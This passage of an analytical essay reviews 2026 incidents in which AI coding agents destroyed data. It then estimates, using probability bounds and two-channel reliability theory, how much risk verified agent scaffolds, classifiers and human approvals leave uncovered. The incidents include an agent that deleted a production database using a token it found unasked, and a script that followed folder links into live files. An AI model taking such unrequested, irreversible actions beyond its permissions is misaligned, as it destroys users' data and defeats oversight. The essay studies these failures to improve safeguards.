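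Approvals failed in different ways. Codex's prompt once displayed only the first of several chained commands, so even a careful reader could not have known what the others would do. A Claude Code user had the full prompts but admitted not reading them before approving repeated deletions of configuration files. In another case, a permission prompt did stop Copilot from deleting a whole folder when the user had asked it to move a file.

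### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how the company lost its production database on 24 April 2026:

1. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It found that some credentials did not match.
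2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions.
4. It sent the delete request straight to Railway's API. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

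The next day, a Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars for which there were no records. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway confirms the main points. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the agent used a token with access to the whole account, and that Railway has since recovered all the data. The recovery took two days, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*.

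The two companies disagree about the tokens and the backups. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups had disappeared with the volume. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies offsite in case of disaster.

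Much of Crane's post is about the agent's "confession", in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent sent the request. The agent's instructions, which Crane also quotes, are more informative. They forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing in the scaffold stopped this one. In Shashank's terms, the rule was delegated to the model and not enforced.

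The agent had a general-purpose command line and a valid token, so it could affect production without going through any interface that a scaffold might have verified. Moon and Varshney's assumption of effect exclusivity would therefore have been false, and a proof about a delete tool would not have helped, because the agent did not use one. A scaffold could have prevented the deletion by blocking access to the file containing the token or to Railway's API. But an engineer who thought that staging work required the API would have allowed access to it, and then only a narrower token would have protected the database.

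### An undo that depended on the route

Railway's website already let users reverse a deletion within 48 hours, but its API did not. Another customer had discovered this eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, after using the same API command to delete the wrong one of two conflicting volumes (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). The post does not mention AI. A Railway employee replied that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made on the website, and that the API's documentation warned that deletion was permanent.

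An engineer who had read about the 48-hour delay could easily have relied on it to guarantee that anything the agent deletes can be restored within two days. That tool assumption was false for deletions made through the API until soon after the PocketOS case, when Railway extended the delay to cover them. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the change on 1 May. Such a guarantee can therefore start or stop holding while the scaffold stays the same.

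In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, alleges that the company's own agent was only supposed to analyse a connection error, but deleted the database and its disk and left an empty replacement. Abdelwahab writes that this agent's destructive operations wait for the user's review. The complaint doesn't mention what the customer saw or approved, so it is unclear whether the review failed or never took place.

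### A production database in the wrong argument, July 2026

The next case rests on one developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) relays in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a report on a Russian security news site. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's production database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure without asking.

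The agent reportedly ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database toolkit Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command may need a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma clears and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma cleared the production database and started to rebuild it from out-of-date files. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the old files did not include them. The developer could restore much of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

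In the notation for tool contracts, where $M(x)$ lists everything that a call with arguments $x$ may change, this command has

$$M(x)=\{\text{shadow}(x)\}$$

A proof that production data survives therefore needs $\text{shadow}(x)$ to be a disposable database in every call that the scaffold permits. An engineer may assume from the word "diff" that the command only reads, and set $M(x)=\varnothing$, which is a false tool assumption. Or the engineer may know about the shadow database and have the scaffold check its address against a list of disposable ones, in which case the environment assumption fails if the list is wrong.

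### The 48,218 files, September 2026

Another developer, apparently named Craig, was using Claude Code on Windows to repair software for analysing stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was supposed to work in a separate copy of the project, called the mirror, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went without trouble, and the last was to rebuild the mirror.

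Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other locations on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. It logged 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live files.

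Nobody has independently confirmed the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the deletion as alleged and reports that the original Reddit post is gone. The mechanism is still plausible, because in an earlier report in Zhong and colleagues' collection, Claude Code followed junctions while removing copies of a project and permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

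Suppose a scaffold had guaranteed that the agent deletes nothing outside the mirror. Let $p$ be the path of a file and $\text{real}(p)$ the place where it leads after the computer has followed every junction. A check on the path's text establishes only the first of these conditions, and the guarantee needs the second:

$$p \text{ starts with the mirror's path} \qquad\qquad \text{real}(p) \text{ is inside the mirror}$$

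If the developer's account is right, the first condition was true and the second false for 48,218 files. L3M's theorem about paths has the same limit, and its run-time check for links protects only L3M's own file tools. A script like this one would need a shell, and the sandbox around the shell would have to provide the protection. Claude Code's built-in sandbox was not an option here because it doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux layer.

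### The Swedish television season, October 2026

The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished version of an entire season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige*. The sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server (summarised in Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

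The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that it had postponed the premiere from 22 November to the following year. Its programme director denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore points out that this does not rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, so the team can re-edit the season. Neither side has explained how the deletion happened, so the case is evidence about backups but not about agents.

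### Which assumptions failed

| Incident | Guarantee that could have applied | Assumption that failed | Would a proof have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS; both companies confirm the deletion | No production volume is deleted without approval | Environment: a forgotten token gave the agent another route to production | Only if the scaffold also blocked the token file or Railway's API |
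| Production database used as a shadow; alleged by one developer | No command changes a production database | Tool, if the scaffold treats "diff" as read-only; environment, if its list of disposable databases is wrong | Only if the scaffold correctly identified the database in every argument |
| 48,218 files; alleged by one developer | No file outside the mirror is deleted | Environment: folders in the mirror led out of it | Only if the check followed junctions to the real location |
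| Swedish television season; an agent's role is alleged and disputed | No finished episode is deleted without approval | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of the agents in these incidents and in the 290 reports ran in scaffolds without a proof, so the cases show which assumptions are fragile, not that proofs failed. They are most useful as a list of assumptions that future proofs should not take for granted.

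The last column makes proofs look better than it should, because it is easy to write a rule that would have prevented an accident after the accident has happened. It is harder to know whether an engineer would have written that rule beforehand. PocketOS did not know what its own token could do, and Anthropic's testers had not thought to forbid Claude from submitting forms before it sent a false tip to the police.

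In the first three incidents, the agent destroyed something valuable while working on something disposable (a staging volume, a shadow database, an old mirror). Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes the same confusion in an agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. The scaffold needs its own way to tell valuable data from disposable data, and these cases suggest that it should not rely on a name, an address or the text of a path. Tests of the safeguard need the same care. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that another developer lost a home directory during such a test.

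### Backups that failed with the data

In these cases, recovery often failed, or seemed to, when someone needed it. But PocketOS got its data back and the July developer got back much of theirs, which lends support to those who would rather undo damage than prevent it.

In the September case, the deletion also reached the folder where Git keeps a project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. A script that deletes Git's files both creates the need for an undo and makes L3M's assumption about Git false. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume also made its backups appear to be gone.

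Two safeguards protect data much better than one only if they fail independently. If a rule against deletion fails once in a hundred risky actions, and so does the backup, independent failures would coincide once in ten thousand. If any action that gets past the rule also destroys the backup, the owner loses the data once in a hundred. A theorem about undo should therefore include a named assumption that the agent cannot reach the stored copies. An engineer can test this by trying to delete a copy with the agent's credentials.

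### What people don't report

Public reports are a skewed sample of what agents do. Someone who restores a file with one Git command has little reason to write about it, so the true share of unrecoverable losses is probably below 40%. A prompt that prevents a deletion rarely leads to a bug report, which makes the Copilot case unusual. But people cannot report harm they never notice, so silent leaks of passwords are probably more common than the collection suggests. In 8% of the reports where the user's awareness is known, the victim remained unaware, and security researchers revealed the harm.

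News coverage also filters which incidents become widely known. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68%, and recognised the harm and apologised in only 21%. Yet in three of the four incidents above, the agent admitted fault, and the admission became the headline. Mistakes by AI also get more coverage than similar mistakes by people. Eleven days before PocketOS lost production data, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume through the same command and received one reply on a support forum.

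The number of reports also differs from the number of losses. One of the 290 reports describes the Codex app for Windows deleting more than 370 GB of files, and at least eight other users described similar damage. In the same forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 GB from a downloads folder. Conversely, three reports of version 3.20.0 of the coding agent Cline deleting recently edited files may all stem from one bug.

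The biggest gap is the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that people publicly report a fraction $r$ of all incidents and that agents completed $N$ runs in the period. The 158 incidents then imply a rate per run of

$$\frac{158}{r\,N}$$

If there were 10 million runs and 1 incident in 100 was reported, an agent would cause an incident about once in 630 runs. With a billion runs and 1 incident in 10 reported, the rate would be about once in 630,000. Zhong and colleagues give neither the number of runs nor the share of incidents reported, and nothing else in the reports narrows the range. For the same reason, Claude Code's 97 reports to Cursor's 37 do not show that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have more users, or users who are more likely to complain on GitHub.

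The companies that operate agents are best placed to supply the missing number, as Anthropic did when it published how often its users approve permission prompts. They would also have to look for incidents in a random sample of runs, including those nobody complained about.

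## Estimating how much risk the proof leaves out

The recorded mishaps come without the total number of runs, so they give no failure rate. A proof still helps estimate the risk because it identifies the events that must happen before its guarantee can fail. If someone can estimate the probabilities of those events, they can use ordinary probability theory to put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

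### The basic bound

If the proof is sound, a run that breaks the guarantee must also break one of the four assumptions, so a violation can't be more likely than that:

$$P(\neg G) \;\le\; P(\neg A_{\text{tool}} \lor \neg A_{\text{call}} \lor \neg A_{\text{env}} \lor \neg A_{\text{appr}}) \;\le\; P(\neg A_{\text{tool}}) + P(\neg A_{\text{call}}) + P(\neg A_{\text{env}}) + P(\neg A_{\text{appr}})$$

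The second step adds up each assumption's chance of failing. This counts a run twice if two assumptions fail in it, so the total can be too high but never too low, even if the assumptions aren't independent.

Suppose the engineer guesses that the tool assumption fails in 1% of runs, the call assumption in 0.1%, the environment assumption in 2% and the approval assumption in 5%. The guarantee then fails in at most 8.1% of runs. A perfect parser would lower that bound only to 8.0%, so the engineer should work on approvals first.

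Patrick Suppes proved this bound in 1966. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states that in any valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs all of them, its uncertainty can equal that sum, so no better bound exists without further information. The sum can leave out premises that the conclusion doesn't need.

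Two more terms are necessary to get from the guarantee to harm in general. Let $W$ mean that the proof is wrong, for instance because of a bug in the checker, and let $H$ mean that the run does serious harm of any kind. Then

$$P(H) \;\le\; P(W) + \sum_i P(\neg A_i) + P(H \land G)$$

where $i$ runs over the four assumptions. The last term covers runs that do harm although the guarantee holds. Nothing in the proof limits this term.

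### When the argument itself may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, study a similar problem in assessments of catastrophic risk. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated the chance on the condition that the argument is sound. If $X$ is the disaster, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(X \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

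In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. They cite a statistical model that estimates that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

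A scaffold proof is the extreme case because, if "sound" means that the proof is valid and its assumptions are true, $P(X \mid \text{sound})$ is zero for any event $X$ that the guarantee forbids. All the risk is then in the second product. The sum in the previous section is a cautious estimate of that product because it treats every false assumption as certain to cause a violation, but a delete tool with a hidden flaw may run for years without receiving the arguments that trigger it. Ord and colleagues note that in their main example, the safety of particle colliders, few people would dispute having "very little idea" of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The chance of a violation when a scaffold proof is unsound is similarly hard to estimate.

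They also divide flaws into inadequate background theories, inadequate models, and mistakes in the calculations. One safety analysis of a collider took about 30 steps. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the whole analysis has a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it reported of less than 2 in a billion per year. A machine-checked proof can take thousands of logical steps without building up errors from step to step, because the checker verifies each one.

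A proof checker does not detect errors in the model that a proof assumes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed this. Proofs about scaffolds likewise contain very few calculation errors but an unknown number of modelling errors.

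A second argument can still hold when the first fails if it doesn't depend on the same beliefs. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN includes the argument that any black holes would decay and, in case that is wrong, a second argument that astronomical observations rule out dangerous ones. For the database agent's query tool, a read-only account provides the second argument. A write then requires both a faulty tool and a badly configured account, so its chance is at most the smaller of the chances of those two faults, rather than their sum.

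### Ten tools

In the survey of MCP servers by Shi and colleagues, 9.93% of tools had code that did not match their description. If an agent uses ten tools and each is inconsistent independently of the others, the chance of at least one inconsistent tool is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0993)^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The sum bound gives 99.3%, which is correct but nearly useless. With eleven tools it passes 100%.

Independence is a poor assumption here, because inconsistent tools cluster. The average server in the survey offered 8.7 tools. If all servers were that size and inconsistencies fell at random, about 60% of servers would have at least one, but the survey found 35%. Differences in server size explain some of the gap, and shared habits and templates probably explain much of the rest. An agent that gets all ten tools from one server therefore has a chance nearer 35% than 65% of having an inconsistent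 tool. If it does have one, it will often have several, since the affected servers averaged about 2.5.

Clustering changes the chance that at least one tool is inconsistent. It doesn't change the sum bound or the expected number of inconsistent tools, which is about one in ten.

Neither figure is the chance that a guarantee fails. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or about 2.5% of all tools. Repeating the calculation with that rate gives 22% for ten independent tools. Many of those side effects would not affect a production database, and a tool must also be called in a way that triggers the fault. However, the 2.5% omits missing safeguards, like the trading tool's request for approval. For a guarantee about deletion, the survey supports a figure below 22% for most sets of ten tools, but it doesn't show how far below.

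A further 2,170 tools, 11.3% of the total, had no description. They count as consistent in the 9.93% figure because they have no description to contradict. For a proof, they are no better than inconsistent tools, because the engineer has no stated contract to assume.

### Two reviewers and the same command

Data on the approval assumption are better because Anthropic had people and its classifier judge the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table. The numbers in brackets are those expected if the people's mistakes and the classifier's were independent.

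| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 (127) | 800 (810) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 (16) | 110 (100) |

The classifier missed 116 commands and the people missed 910, so independence predicts that both would miss

$$1053 \times \frac{116}{1053} \times \frac{910}{1053} \approx 100$$

Both reviewers missed the same 110 commands. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments, so some commands were apparently harder for both reviewers to recognise.

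The bottom row matters most to anyone thinking of adding a person behind the classifier. People refused 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those that the classifier had allowed, so adding human review to the classifier reduces the share of commands that get through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Adding the classifier to human review has a much larger effect, reducing that share from 86.4% to 10.4%.

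This is somewhat unfair to people, who had to spot the dangerous command in a stream of ordinary prompts. They might do better if they reviewed only the requests that a classifier flagged as doubtful. But the classifier allowed the commands in the bottom row, so a person would never see them under that arrangement.

These percentages also apply only to the planted commands, because a reviewer's miss rate depends on which requests arrive. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. In Anthropic's earlier collection of real cases where Claude overstepped, the rate was 17%.

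The approval term in the bound also depends on $d$, the fraction of runs in which a dangerous request reaches the reviewers. Assuming at most one such request per run and the miss rates above, the chance that a run includes a wrongly approved request is about $0.86\,d$ with people alone and $0.10\,d$ with both reviewers. Both reviewers together would let a dangerous request through in about 1% of runs if $d$ were 1 in 10, while people alone would do so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs if $d$ were 1 in 10,000. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else has published a value for $d$.

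### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

Nuclear engineers have long had to combine two imperfect safeguards. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, and its designers had to show only that it fails at most 1 in 1,000 times when the reactor should shut down. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler.

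Experiments with independently written programs have shown that their failure rates can't simply be multiplied, so two rates of 1 in 1,000 don't give a joint rate of one in a million. Some demands are hard for everyone, which makes one program more likely to fail when the other does.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying is legitimate. The second system, or "channel", has to be simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Let $p$ be the chance that the tested channel fails on a demand, and $q$ the chance that the simple channel is not perfect. The argument goes:

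1. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair never fails. So the pair can fail only if the tested channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect channel, that it fails every time the tested one does.
3. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. It gives no information about whether the tested channel will fail on today's demand.
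4. So the two chances can be multiplied, and the pair fails on a demand with probability at most $p \times q$.

Only step 3 fails for two ordinary channels, because whether a channel fails on a particular demand depends on how hard that demand is, while whether the channel is imperfect does not.

Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ exactly, and doubts about them can be connected. An assessor who watches the tested channel fail may begin to wonder whether the designers misunderstood the requirements, which would be bad news for the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for faults common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always causes a failure:

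$$P(\text{pair fails}) \;\le\; C + p\,q$$

With $p = 10^{-3}$, $q = 10^{-2}$ and $C = 10^{-5}$, the bound is 2 in 100,000. If engineers improve both channels until $p$ and $q$ are $10^{-4}$, the product drops to 1 in 100 million and the bound drops to just above 1 in 100,000. Improving the channels further would barely lower the bound, because $C$ alone contributes 1 in 100,000.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) covers assessors whose beliefs about the two channels are connected. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, someone who is 95% sure that $p$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% sure that $q$ is too can be 85% sure that the pair's failure rate is below $10^{-8}$. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood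 and colleagues) extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which can fail but hardly ever does.

### Could a verified scaffold be the second channel?

Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel analysis seems at first to fit a scaffold well. The language model is the complicated channel, which developers can test but can't prove correct, and the scaffold's guard is the simple one. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends this general arrangement, in which less complex systems, some of them highly assured conventional software, guard the AI. Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a version that is closer to a scaffold, in which one channel performs the whole task and the other only monitors it and raises an alarm. The bound for that version has the same form. False alarms are usually less serious in a scaffold than in an aircraft, where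 they can be dangerous, because wrongly refusing a deletion usually only causes a delay.

A valid proof does not guarantee perfection, since the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat a proof as evidence that $q$ is low, and consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a well-analysed channel.

Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the gap with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had met its requirement exactly. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a monitored property matches the event it stands for varies from one occasion to the next, so the match shouldn't be called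 "perfect". The label "test" stands for "no customer needs this database" in the same way. Even a guard that handled labels perfectly could be relying on labels that are right only most of the time.

The label also belongs in $C$, because both channels read it. If the listing wrongly labels a live database "test", the model proposes deleting it and the guard allows it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model proposes a forbidden deletion in 1 run in 1,000 and the guard has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The product is 1 in 100,000. If a wrong label also leads to a deletion in 1 run in 5,000, the bound rises to 21 in 100,000, and the label accounts for 20 of those 21.

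Attackers cause a different problem because they undermine step 3. A fault in Sizewell's secondary system doesn't affect when the reactor overheats. But an attacker who finds a hole in a scaffold will write text to make the model use it, so the model becomes more likely to fail when the guard is imperfect. The safe course is to set $p = 1$, as scaffold proofs do when they allow the model to output anything. The bound then becomes $C + q$, and the model's good behaviour in tests no longer reduces it.

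The estimates also have to stay current. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can support a value of $p$ down to about 1 in 10,000, provided the tests have the same mix of demands as real operation. That mix is hard to reproduce because developers replace models every few months and let people use them for almost anything. If final checks find a fault in the possibly perfect channel, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the channel has to be replaced. Scaffold developers normally patch the fault and release a new version, and somebody has to estimate $q$ again for that version.

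I would expect a small guard around an agent with one job to come closest to meeting these conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, explain that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify the possible harms and work out how dependable it has to be. They write that correctness is hard even to specify for general-purpose agents. The term $P(H \land G)$ is therefore likely to be larger for a general assistant than for an agent that only removes old databases.

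### What nobody has measured

Each term in the bound has some evidence near it, but none has the number that the bound requires.

| Term | Nearest evidence | Missing number |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is wrong | Several false proofs that Lean accepted in 2026 | How often a published scaffold theorem is false |
| Tool | About 2.5% of tools mainly have undeclared side effects | How often a call has an effect that the guarantee forbids |
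| Call | Individual parser bugs and mismatched defaults | How often a tool reads a permitted call differently |
| Environment | Incidents in tests and in real use | How often a relevant change falls outside the model |
| Approval | People approved 86% of planted dangerous commands | How often real runs produce dangerous requests |
| Harm outside the guarantee | 61% of reported file incidents and exploits were overwriting or leaks, which a rule about deletion omits | The rate of such harm per run |

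The evidence is in different units (shares of tools, of planted commands and of public reports), so adding the figures would be meaningless. Converting them to chances per run requires the missing numbers.

Even a complete set of upper bounds would not give the percentage of risk that a proof leaves out, because that percentage also depends on the risk without the proof. Let $m$ be the risk per run that the verified checks remove and $u$ the risk that remains. The share left out is

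$$\frac{u}{m+u}$$

If $m$ is 10 in 10,000 runs and $u$ is 1 in 10,000, the proof leaves out 9% of the risk. Suppose the developer then switches to a better model that makes forbidden requests a twentieth as often, while $u$, which comes from wrong labels, stays the same. The share left out rises to 67%, although the scaffold, the proof and the assumptions have not changed, so advocates and sceptics could both be right if they are considering different models.

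An operator could estimate both quantities by counting how often the scaffold refuses a request that would have broken the guarantee, and how often the guarantee breaks anyway. This takes many runs. In Shashank's 18 runs of the returns assistant, the guard never had to block anything, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 15% of runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a block, and the result would hold only for that model and those tasks, with no attacker present.
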